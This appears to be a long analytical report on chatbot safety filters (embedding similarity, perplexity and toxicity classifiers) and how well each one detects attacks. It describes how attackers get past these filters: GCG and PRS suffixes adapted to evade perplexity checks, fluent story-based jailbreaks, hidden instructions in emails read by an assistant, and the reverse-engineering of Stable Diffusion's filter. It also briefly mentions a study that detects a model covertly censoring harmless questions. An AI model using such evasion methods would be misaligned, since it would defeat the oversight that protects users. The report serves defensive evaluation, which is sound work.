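The gate works on templated attacks and largely fails on varied ones. This holds with either of the two AUCs the study gives for some combinations, such as 0.719 and 0.618 for JailbreakBench in English. Translation weakened the gate on Safe-Guard, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate stayed between 78.5% and 87.7%. Other embedding models also did poorly on Aegis, where multilingual-e5-large detected 3.9% of the English prompts and jina-embeddings-v3 detected 3.8%. For the chatbot service with 10 million prompts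 a day, 1,000 of them harmful, a 3.3% detection rate at the same false-positive rate would mean catching 33 harmful prompts and raising almost 100,000 false alarms.

Aegis is arguably an unfair test, since it contains many kinds of unsafe content and the codebook contains only jailbreaks and similar attacks. A developer who stored examples of the other kinds would probably catch more. But poor coverage can't fully explain the misses, because the gate caught only about a quarter of the harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate even on prompt-injection-safety, the codebook's own source.

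At a fixed threshold, storing more examples makes the filter flag more harmless items as well as more harmful ones. The score is the highest similarity to anything in the codebook, so adding an example can raise an item's score but never lower it. When Alanova and colleagues went from a quarter of the codebook to all of it, detection on Aegis in English rose from 16.9% to 28.8%, and the false-positive rate rose from 5.5% to 11.8%. In the same chatbot service, the full codebook would catch about 120 more harmful prompts a day and flag about 630,000 more harmless ones. A developer can raise the threshold to compensate, but the study doesn't report how much of the extra detection would remain. On Safe-Guard, some results for translated prompts fall when the codebook grows, which is impossible at a fixed threshold, so the team must have changed the threshold between those runs.

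### Where the 96.2% cut came from

According to the abstract, the gate substantially reduced successful attacks "under strict low–false-positive constraints". The 96.2% cut on prompt-injection-safety can't have come from such a setting. At a 1% false-positive rate, the gate caught between 20% and 26% of that dataset's harmful prompts, depending on the language, so about 370 to 400 of the 500 test prompts would have reached the target model. Only 4 to 14 of the 500 translated prompts actually passed, a figure obtained by dividing the reported number of attacks that succeeded after filtering by their reported share of the prompts that passed.

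The study does not state which threshold it used for this experiment. The most likely value is 0.66, which the team fixed as a single threshold for all languages and describes as approximating a 1% false-positive rate. In English, the full codebook caught 98.1% of the harmful prompts in prompt-injection-safety and flagged 80.1% of the harmless ones. Those rates are consistent with 0.66, since the gate flagged 28.4% of harmless prompts at 0.725 and came close to 1% only at 0.79.

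Even a threshold of 0.66 doesn't explain the translated results. With one of the two Russian translations, the full codebook caught 82% of harmful prompts and flagged 44% of harmless ones, but the attack experiment implies that the gate stopped 98% of harmful prompts. Either the threshold was even looser, which would cause more false alarms, or some of the 500 test prompts were also in the codebook. Either way, developers shouldn't expect a 96.2% cut from a gate that users would tolerate.

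The 50.0% cut on Safe-Guard is more credible because the number of prompts that passed fits a false-positive rate below 2%. This result also shows that a detection rate can overstate how much harm a gate prevents. With one Russian translation, the gate stopped about 72% of the harmful prompts but only 50 of the 94 that had succeeded against Qwen3-4B. The prompts it missed had a success rate of 31%, compared with 14% for those it caught.

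The right threshold also depends on the traffic, even with the same embedding model. At a threshold of about 0.66, BGE-M3 flagged fewer than 2% of Safe-Guard's harmless English prompts but apparently 80% of those in prompt-injection-safety, perhaps because that dataset's harmless prompts resemble its harmful ones in style. The threshold also varied by model. On Safe-Guard in English, a 1% false-positive rate required a threshold of 0.68 with BGE-M3, 0.72 with jina-embeddings-v3 and 0.87 with multilingual-e5-large.

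### The first Stable Diffusion filter

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator with a safety filter on its output. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out from its code how the filter operated in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The filter embedded each finished image with CLIP, an OpenAI model that places pictures and their captions in the same embedding space. It then compared the image with 17 stored concepts and blacked it out if its similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold. If the image was close to any of three further "special care" concepts, the filter lowered all 17 thresholds.

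The developers had published the concepts only as embeddings, to spare users the explicit words. Rando and colleagues embedded a long list of candidate words and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 were sexual, and none covered violence or gore. The three special-care concepts described children, but they only made the filter stricter about sexual content, so it let through violent images of children.

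The filter missed violence because nobody had put it on the list, so a better embedding model wouldn't have helped. Developers who used the filter couldn't easily see this gap, because the list was made of embeddings, which people can't read. Anyone who inherits a filter like this would benefit from asking for its examples in plain words.

The filter also made mistakes on the subjects it did cover. It blocked 8 of 15 attempts to generate Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", because CLIP happened to place pictures of Trump near one of the forbidden concepts. The filter could also miss a sexual image that contained innocent detail, because it used a single embedding to represent the whole scene. When the researchers tested one crowded scene, explicit images got past the filter about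 half of the time.

Developers still use similarity to protect image generators, sometimes without refusing the prompts that match. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) compares a prompt with stored unsafe concepts and re-encodes the prompt if it matches, so a false alarm may only alter the picture slightly. Choosing a threshold involves the same trade-off, and retrieving too many of the closest concepts brings in some that are only weakly related to the prompt.

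### What training adds to raw similarity

The strongest defence of embeddings is that the gates described so far use them badly. Cosine similarity gives every number in an embedding a fixed role, whether or not it has anything to do with harm. A classifier can learn from labelled examples which numbers matter. The simplest kind computes

score(x) = w · f(x) + b

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the embedding model itself unchanged, or "frozen". In the chemistry example, a classifier could put all of its weight on the third number. The two dangerous requests would score 0.6 and the two harmless questions 0, so any threshold between those values would sort all four correctly.

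Real embeddings contain information that cosine similarity does not use well, although no single number in them represents harm. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in models that match images with text, adding "not" to a text moves its embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but similarity matching fails to use this information. Cao showed that negation can also be recovered from text embeddings. For each sentence, Cao compared a paraphrase with a negation, measured how much each number in the embedding helped to tell them apart, and gave the helpful numbers more weight. This significantly improved the handling of negation without changing the embedding model. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains the embedding model on examples of negation.

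A classifier is also trained on harmless examples, so it can learn to separate harmful questions from innocent ones that resemble them. A list of bad examples contains no information about which similar questions are innocent.

Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) made the best-known case for this approach in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*. The NVIDIA researchers combined three datasets into 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks, and tried several classifiers on embeddings from four models. Their best detector used embeddings from the company Snowflake and a random forest, a classifier in which many small decision trees vote. They compared it with open detectors of the time, including Meta's PromptGuard, a language model fine-tuned to recognise attacks.

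| Test set | Random forest: detection | Random forest: false positives | PromptGuard: detection | PromptGuard: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of their own data | 78.1% | 0.9% | 87.8% | 19.7% |
| JailbreakHub | 95.7% | 0.4% | 95.5% | 50.7% |
| ToxicChat | 18.7% | 0.2% | 81.3% | 2.0% |

On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts from online communities, the random forest far outperformed every other method in the comparison. GPT-3.5, used as an LLM judge, flagged 72% of the harmless prompts. Around the same time, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) found in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* that a random forest trained on OpenAI's embeddings beat four public detectors on AUC and precision.

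But the JailbreakHub result may overstate how well the random forest detects jailbreaks. Galinkin and Sablotny took most of their training data from the same research project that produced JailbreakHub, so some test prompts may also have been in the training set. On ToxicChat, which came from a different source, the random forest missed 81% of the jailbreaks, and PromptGuard was clearly the better detector.

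The study also directly compares training with similarity, and the difference is smaller than the headline result suggests. Its similarity method gave each prompt the label of its closest match in a collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. With NVIDIA's NV-Embed embeddings, this caught 88.0% of the jailbreaks in the held-out data and flagged 3.1% of the other prompts. A neural network trained on the same embeddings caught 86.9% and flagged 2.4%. The random forest on Snowflake embeddings cut false alarms to 0.9% but caught fewer jailbreaks. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having harmless examples, which a simple list of forbidden texts lacks.

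### How trained classifiers did in later tests

Later studies confirmed the weakness seen on ToxicChat. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) trained embedding classifiers to detect hidden intentions in a model's answers, such as a model that censors harmless questions about one subject. The classifiers were very accurate when the test answers concerned the same subject as the training answers. When the same behaviour appeared with a new subject, they failed and often flagged harmless answers as manipulative, because they had learned the topic along with the behaviour. Classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity have similar trouble. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that standard tests overstate their AUC by 8 to 16.5 points, and *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that they learn phrasing and trigger words.

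Fine-tuning a whole model now usually seems to work better than training a classifier on frozen embeddings. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared detectors based on words, embeddings, attack structure and fine-tuned language models. The fine-tuned models did best overall, but no detector did best on every test set, and a simple word-based one remained competitive on a set designed to be difficult. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) still uses the NVIDIA detector, under the name NeMoGuard, as a baseline.

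Matching against stored examples is also used within larger systems. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) combines it with other checks on prompts and answers, and stopped 93.9% of jailbreaks against one model, compared with 72.0% for the best alternative. It flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, mostly because of cautious matching, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%.

One natural use of raw similarity is keeping a chatbot on its subject. The developer stores examples of permitted questions and blocks anything that resembles none of them. Embeddings are better suited to this than to detecting harm because the gate only has to judge topic. Harmless short remarks can still be blocked. API7 warns that "ok, thanks" resembles no example on a typical list, and its gateway refuses the whole request if one screened message fails.

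Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, found a case where a similarity gate outperformed a trained classifier. They built two versions of a gate for a Japanese chatbot about export controls, using 86 questions on the subject and 86 others. One version measured similarity to the average embedding of the permitted questions, and the other was a trained classifier. They then added up to five export-control terms to each of 336 off-topic questions to see whether the gate would still refuse them. With five added terms and the largest embedding model, the similarity gate refused every question and the classifier refused only 51%. With multilingual-e5-large, however, the similarity gate refused 9% and the classifier 68%.

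The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Rzepka and colleagues used all 86 permitted questions to build the gate and had none left to test how often it would turn away legitimate users.

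## Blocking text that a language model finds improbable

An embedding gate needs a list of bad examples. A perplexity gate needs only a language model, because it blocks text for being improbable, whatever its subject. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text x of t tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

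where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all t tokens.

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens in "Salt dissolves in water" probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0001 and its fourth root is 0.1, so the perplexity is 1/0.1 = 10. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If the last word is instead "trombone", with a probability of 0.00002, the perplexity rises to 100.

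A single odd word makes such a difference only because the sentence is short. In a long prompt, ordinary text can hide a strange passage. If 80 tokens have a perplexity of 10 and the next 20 have a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 40.

The score also depends on the model that computes it, since a model trained on contracts predicts legal prose well. Some developers use this dependence to select training data, by comparing two models' losses on the same document.

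### Why machine-made attacks stood out

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), published in 2023, is a program that adds a suffix of about 20 tokens to a forbidden request and keeps changing those tokens until a model complies. The original procedure selects changes that make compliance more likely and doesn't reward grammar or sense. The suffixes are therefore a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and scraps of code, in which each token is very unlikely to follow the one before.

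Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 of these prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small open model from OpenAI. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the prompts they counted as real attacks scored above 200. Prompts in proper English generally scored much lower. A blocklist was useless because every suffix could be different, but nearly all of them were improbable, so perplexity looked like a natural filter.

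However, many harmless prompts were also improbable. Alon and Kamfonas measured the perplexity of about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of those high-scoring prompts were very short. Code, mathematics, misspellings and foreign words also raised perplexity.

The researchers then added prompt length as a second measurement, because many of the harmless prompts with huge perplexity scores were only a few words long, while a GCG prompt contains a whole request plus a suffix. They trained a classifier made of small decision trees on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test data and, judging by its published scores, wrongly flagged only one or two of roughly 26,000 harmless prompts. But it caught none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand. The GCG result may also overstate the classifier's accuracy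 on new requests, because all of the attacks came from 67 requests with about 20 suffixes each, so the training and test data probably shared many requests.

### The windowed filter

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) used a windowed filter to catch strange passages hidden in long prompts. The filter splits a prompt into chunks of ten tokens and flags the prompt if any chunk is too improbable. They compared it with a plain filter that scores the whole prompt.

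For both filters, they set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests mentioned earlier, so none of those requests would trigger the filter in its original wording. The model's refusal training was supposed to handle them, and the filter only had to stop suffixes that undermined that training.

Across five models, the windowed perplexity filter caught every GCG attack and the plain one missed at most 1%. But the plain filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%, depending on which model computed the perplexity. At 6.3%, a chatbot service with 10 million daily prompts would have about 630,000 false alarms a day. Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed" and suggested passing suspicious prompts to other defences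 instead of discarding them.

### The two checks in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety gates to chatbots, includes two perplexity checks alongside the detector trained on embeddings. Both use gpt2-large, a bigger version of GPT-2. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends them as a fast, inexpensive alternative to asking a language model whether each prompt is safe. In the company's recommended set-up, they took an average of 115 milliseconds on a graphics processor but about two seconds on an ordinary processor (CPU).

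The *prefix and suffix check* measures perplexity at the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words, and flags the prompt if either value is above 1,845.65. NVIDIA reports that it catches 49 of 50 GCG attacks and flags 0.04% of other prompts. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, so this detection rate doesn't show how well the check works on new ones. On new attacks of exactly the same kind, the expected rate is about 96%, and 91% would not be surprising.

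A different set of attacks could give a much worse result. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter whose threshold came from outside data, and the filter let through 62% of GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B.

The *length-per-perplexity check*, whose mistakes the first section counted, divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and compares the result with a threshold of 89.79. According to NVIDIA's documentation, jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity, but high perplexity lowers this score. The check therefore flags long, predictable text, the opposite of what the prefix and suffix check flags. The table shows the results of both checks on four invented prompts, with length counted in characters.

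| Prompt | Perplexity at start or end | Prefix and suffix check | Length ÷ perplexity | Length-per-perplexity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with a nonsense suffix | 5,000 | Flags | 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4 | Lets through |
| Long role-play jailbreak | 30 | Lets through | 3,000 ÷ 20 = 150 | Flags |
| Textbook pages pasted by a pupil | 25 | Lets through | 4,000 ÷ 16 = 250 | Flags |
| Short dangerous request in plain English | Not measured | Lets through | 80 ÷ 40 = 2 | Lets through |

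Looking for long, fluent prompts makes some sense, because people who write jailbreaks by hand often set up an elaborate story or a character with special permissions. But many harmless tasks also need long prompts. When NVIDIA inspected the false alarms, it found many prompts that read like system prompts, as well as some jailbreaks that the dataset had wrongly labelled harmless.

The threshold also guarantees that the check misses more than half of the jailbreaks. NVIDIA set it at the jailbreaks' mean score, which a few extremely high scores pull well above the median of 47.32. As a result, the check catches only 31.19% of the jailbreaks.

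Lowering the threshold to the jailbreaks' median score would catch half of them, but the false-positive rate would rise from 7.44% to as much as 25%. Catching three-quarters would mean flagging more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. Raising the threshold wouldn't separate the two groups cleanly either, because the highest score in NVIDIA's data, 3,418.62, belonged to a prompt labelled harmless.

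### Code and other languages

A model's perplexity is low for text that resembles its training data. GPT-2's training data was mostly English web pages, so its perplexity is high for a Polish sentence or a list of variable names, even when a Polish speaker or a programmer would find the text routine. Code also contains names and numbers that no model could predict. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes Google's own tests, warns of the same problem with web addresses and mathematics, and adds that there may be no single threshold that suits every topic.

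Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a perplexity filter from mostly English text and set it to accept 99.9% of normal text. To measure how much language matters, they translated 300 harmful requests into twelve languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals but 69% of the Finnish versions, 52% of the Polish and 38% of the French. Because it accepted nearly all the same requests in English, it was reacting to the language. It would probably reject harmless questions in Finnish just as often.

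Boreiko and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to grammar, since languages with many word endings did worse on average. Script seems to explain the differences better. The filter rejected 17% to 69% of requests in each of the eight languages that use Latin letters, but at most 1% in Russian, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, probably because the tokenizer splits those four scripts into very small pieces that follow one another in common patterns.

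A low rejection rate in Chinese doesn't mean a filter works in Chinese. NVIDIA's prefix and suffix check counts words by the spaces between them, so a long Chinese prompt without spaces would count as one word and skip the check.

### Harmful requests in ordinary prose

A clear request for instructions to make a poison uses common words in a common order, so a language model can predict it about as well as it can predict a request for a recipe. The same is true of a jailbreak that puts the request inside a story.

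Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and tested them against a perplexity filter, using five thresholds and placing the filter in front of six language models. The filter flagged none of them in 3,000 trials. The trials were not fully independent, because the filter scored the same 100 prompts each time, but zero detections out of 100 prompts still means that its detection rate on such prompts is unlikely to be above about 4%.

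Zhang and colleagues found much the same when they tested five kinds of jailbreak besides GCG, including hand-written prompts, requests in several languages and attacks spread over a conversation. The perplexity filter blocked none of them.

Automated attacks have also become more fluent since GCG. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined 21 prompts before and after an attack program called BEAST altered them. The attack raised the average perplexity of only nine prompts and the maximum perplexity of only two. Perplexity varied so much among harmless prompts that any threshold would have misclassified many prompts.

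Google tested the perplexity filter against a different danger, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email that an AI assistant reads for its user. One attack method produced strings of unrelated words, and the filter caught 68% to 90% of these while flagging at most 1% of harmless emails. It did poorly against attacks written in readable English.

The filter was much less useful in later tests on Gemini 2.0. With the filter on, three attack methods not designed to evade it still succeeded 65%, 98% and nearly 100% of the time. Even the method that had earlier produced nonsense succeeded in 98% of attempts. Its published example starts with a readable paragraph and ends with only a short run of nonsense, which may be why the filter no longer caught it.

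### What attackers lose by writing more natural text

An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can search for an attack string that is effective and also looks probable to the model. Jain and colleagues tried this in 2023 and found it difficult. As they put more weight on low perplexity, the attacks soon became no more effective than the plain requests. The windowed filter still caught about 80% of the most natural-looking attacks that had any remaining effect. They suggested that filters might work better against attacks on text than they had against attacks on images.

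Boreiko and colleagues tested that idea with stronger attacks. Their filter uses an *n-gram model*, which predicts each token from the one before it by counting how often the pair occurs in a trillion tokens of text. If "dissolves" occurs 1,000 times and "in" follows it 600 times, the model gives "in" a probability of about 0.6. The filter computes perplexity over every run of eight tokens and blocks a prompt if any run scores too high. It needs only a table of counts, not a neural network, and anyone can see which pair of tokens caused a block.

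The filter cut the success rates of the two strongest nonsense attacks, GCG and a random-search method called PRS, to almost zero when the attacks were not adapted to it. Once the researchers adapted them, both regained most of their success. Averaged over ten open models, PRS succeeded 89% of the time without the filter and 82% with it after adaptation, while GCG went from 28% to 24%. The filter hardly affected attacks that already wrote readable text, but these remained weaker than the adapted version of PRS.

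The study also compared the n-gram filter with a windowed filter that uses the target model's perplexity. The table shows how PRS performed against Llama-2-7B on 50 harmful requests after adapting to each filter.

| Filter | Successful attacks | Median computation per attack (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| N-gram perplexity | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| The model's own perplexity, in windows | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

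The windowed filter made an attack require nearly seven times as much computation but stopped no more attacks than the table of counts did. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this extra computation creates a false sense of security, because a defender who tests with limited computing power may wrongly conclude that an attack is impossible. It is also a weak deterrent, since the longer attack takes about 40 minutes at 100 trillion operations a second, a modest rate for one data-centre chip.

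A stricter threshold gives more protection. With the n-gram filter set to reject 5% of normal text, PRS struggled to succeed more than 25% of the time against Llama-2-7B. If the filter also rejected 5% of harmless prompts, the chatbot service would flag about 500,000 of them a day. The attackers in this study knew the filter's exact details, which outsiders usually would not. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier.

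### Detectors that measure the model's own uncertainty

*SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak filters, describes a shift from measuring a prompt's perplexity to judging its meaning, and then to reasoning about what its author wants. Some researchers still measure surprise, but in the model's response instead of the user's prompt.

*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) has a model write the first ten tokens of its answer and measures how improbable each one is according to that model. Tokens that matter more to the answer's meaning get more weight. The theory is that a safety-trained model assigns high probability to its tokens when it answers a harmless question or refuses a harmful one, but lower probability when a jailbreak pushes it into an answer it was trained not to give.

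The detector caught between 94% and 100% of successful jailbreaks on four Llama models, but 33% on Vicuna, a model with little safety training. On Falcon3, the jailbreaks had lower uncertainty scores than harmless prompts, though none of those jailbreaks had worked.

The larger problem is the threshold. Rubenbauer and colleagues set it at the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts, so the detector flags about a quarter of harmless traffic. In the chatbot service, that would mean 2.5 million false alarms a day and a precision of about 0.04%, even if the detector caught 98% of jailbreak attempts. The precision of 53% to 76% reported for the Llama models comes from a test in which a third of the prompts were jailbreak attempts.

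*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tracks how a model's uncertainty rises and falls from layer to layer as it processes a prompt, instead of taking one uncertainty score. The method is based on the theory that jailbreaks produce a characteristic pattern. It needs no training but does need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. Like the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, which also read internal signals, it has to be judged at a low false-positive rate.

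### Where a perplexity gate is still useful

A perplexity gate can still stop crude attacks made of machine-generated nonsense, with little overhead. It works best when normal traffic is fairly long English prose and the gate scores short windows instead of the whole prompt. In Google's email tests, a gate with a 20-token window caught 81% of the nonsense attacks without flagging any harmless emails. The same gate would be a poor choice for a coding assistant or a service with users in Finland, because much of their normal traffic isn't English prose.

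At a false-positive rate of 0.04%, NVIDIA's prefix and suffix check would flag about 4,000 harmless prompts a day in the chatbot service, a number that 20 reviewers could handle. But few of the 1,000 harmful prompts are likely to have a nonsense suffix. If 100 did, the reviewers would find about 96 real attacks among some 4,100 flagged prompts. It may make more sense to block flagged prompts automatically and ask the user to rephrase. Someone who sends 20 prompts a day would then have a harmless prompt blocked about once every four months.

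The length-per-perplexity check is much harder to justify, because at its default setting it would wrongly flag about 744,000 prompts a day. A service that expects only short questions could get much of the same effect from a limit on prompt length, which needs no language model and which users can understand.

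## Screening AI conversations with a toxicity classifier

Unlike a perplexity gate, which flags improbable wording, a toxicity classifier estimates whether people would find a text toxic. Its developer collects comments from public websites, asks several people to rate each one, and trains a language model to predict the ratings from the words alone. If seven of ten raters call a comment toxic, the developer might record it as "toxic" or as 0.7. The trained classifier gives new text a score from 0 to 1. When used as a safety gate, it scores a chatbot's prompts or answers instead of comments.

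Jigsaw's Perspective API made toxicity screening easy. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that the tool was free, covered 18 languages and answered in about a tenth of a second. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day.

### What the raters judged

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that raters could call a comment toxic if it met either condition alone. Jigsaw therefore trained Perspective on labels that don't quite match its public definition.

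Neither ground concerns what someone could do with a chatbot's answer. The table applies both grounds to two messages like those the school chemistry chatbot received.

| Message to a chatbot | Rude, or likely to drive people away? | Would a full answer help someone do harm? |
|---|---|---|
| "Good evening. Could you kindly explain how to make a nerve agent at home?" | Probably not | Yes |
| "This damn burette is broken again and I look like an idiot." | Probably | No |

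A threshold low enough to stop the first message would probably stop the second too, along with most other swearing.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a similar case on Twitter. In a 2021 study, a widely used toxicity service gave many prominent American drag queens' accounts higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. Drag queens often trade mock insults as a friendly way of coping with hostility.

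The score also doesn't depend on who is speaking to whom. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". A stranger grooming a 13-year-old might send it, but so might an older sibling keeping a present secret. A classifier that receives only the text must give it the same score in both cases.

Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a collection in which half of the comments were toxic, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of toxicity in traffic where toxic messages are rare. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that its public documentation omits. Operators have to split longer texts and score each piece.

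### From comments to chatbot prompts

Chatbot users mostly ask questions and give instructions, while people who comment on social media mostly state opinions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, measured how much this difference matters for toxicity detection. They collected 10,166 prompts that people typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, during two weeks in spring 2023. Four researchers used Perspective to help label the prompts and found 7.1% of them toxic. Jailbreaks made up 1.75% of the prompts.

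At Jigsaw's recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective had a precision of 90.9% but caught only 2.7% of the toxic prompts. Given the size of the test set, it must have flagged about eleven prompts, ten of them toxic, and missed about 350 other toxic prompts. It caught 1.2% of the jailbreaks, which was probably a single prompt.

A much lower threshold would have caught more toxic prompts but also flagged many harmless ones. To save labelling work, Lin and colleagues treated every prompt that Perspective scored below about 0.04 as harmless. In a trial, this missed only 1 of 48 toxic prompts, but about 39% of all prompts scored above that level, including roughly a third of the harmless ones. Used as a filter, the same threshold would produce more than three million false alarms a day for the chatbot service with 10 million daily prompts. The team found that higher scores usually meant more toxic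 prompts, but that no threshold separated toxic prompts from harmless ones well.

The team also trained copies of one small language model, RoBERTa, on different datasets and tested them all on ToxicChat. The copy trained on Jigsaw's public comments caught 19.0% of the toxic prompts, while the copy trained on ToxicChat's own prompts caught 68.7%. The comparison favours the second copy, because its training and test prompts came from the same chatbot in the same two weeks. But both copies used the same model, so the gap must come from the training data.

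These results are old, and Jigsaw may have improved Perspective since. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer test of Perspective on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had published for testing moderation tools. Perspective caught 55% of the harmful texts and flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. The harmful texts involved sexual content, hate, violence or self-harm, so many of them resembled abusive comments more than a polite request for a poison would.

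### Answers written by language models

A toxicity classifier that screens a chatbot's answers has to classify text that no person wrote. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight hate-speech detectors, including Perspective, on such text. They asked six language models to write about 34 groups of people, using three hostile prompts and three neutral or positive ones, each with and without a jailbreak. After removing refusals, they had 7,838 texts, and human labellers judged 3,641 of them hateful.

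Perspective caught 86.7% of the hateful texts. Most of the detectors did better on machine-written text than on comments by people, so machine authorship can't explain the poor results on ToxicChat. A more likely explanation is that requests to a chatbot, unlike hate speech, don't resemble what Perspective's raters judged.

However, Perspective also flagged about 22% of the harmless texts. It would probably flag ordinary answers less often, since every text in the test was about a religion, nationality, sexual orientation or similar identity.

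The false alarm rate also depended heavily on which model wrote the text. Perspective wrongly flagged 18.5% of the harmless texts from GPT-3.5 and 53.7% of those from GPT-4. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to swearing, which appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. The jailbreaks probably caused much of the swearing, so Perspective would have wrongly flagged fewer of GPT-4's usual answers.

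Shen and colleagues concluded that detectors become less effective as language models advance, but the evidence is thin because it comes mostly from GPT-4. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the test on the original texts and got almost the same overall result for Perspective, with a detection rate of 87.3% and a precision of 77.0%. They then tried to extend the test to newer models, but GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, both released by OpenAI in 2025, wrote no hateful text, even with the jailbreaks. Neither did the version of GPT-4 then available, so the study could not measure a detection rate for any of these models.

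If a chatbot almost never writes hate speech, nearly every answer that a hate-speech filter flags will be a false alarm.

### Dialect, identity and swearing

A classifier trained on people's ratings also reproduces their prejudices. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that raters tended to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as they were tweets by others. Raters labelled fewer tweets in African American English as offensive when they were told which dialect a tweet was probably in. Some of the bias therefore came from the rating process, and more data labelled the same way wouldn't remove it.

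Newer classifiers still show the problem. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times that of text in standard American English. But an operator can't tell from this ratio how many more messages the filter would block. With a threshold of 0.8, it might block hardly any messages in African American English if the averages were 0.09 and 0.05, but could block a great many if they were 0.72 and 0.40.

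Mentioning an identity group can also raise a toxicity score. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because identity terms appeared disproportionately in abusive training comments. Jigsaw published this finding and ran a public competition to reduce the bias.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, and found that the services still often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too many posts that argued against hatred or used a reclaimed slur, and missed hatred expressed in coded language. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four services and found the largest differences between groups in comments about sexual orientation. Light rewording also often changed a verdict from "unsafe"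 to "safe".

In HateBench, "gay" was the most influential word for all three detectors whose decisions the researchers analysed. Becker and colleagues report that Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". But the count is doubtful, because the team generated only 486 texts about each group. The original study's results also didn't show this problem with harmless texts, and Becker and colleagues suspect that their own choice of thresholds caused it.

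Evidence on swearing is mixed. HateCheck, a 2021 collection of short test sentences, includes harmless swearing used for emphasis, and the four classifiers tested on it handled these sentences almost perfectly. They got only about 18% to 40% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs right. Profanity did cause false alarms in HateBench, but its texts also named a group of people, which makes a swear word look much more like an attack than it does on its own.

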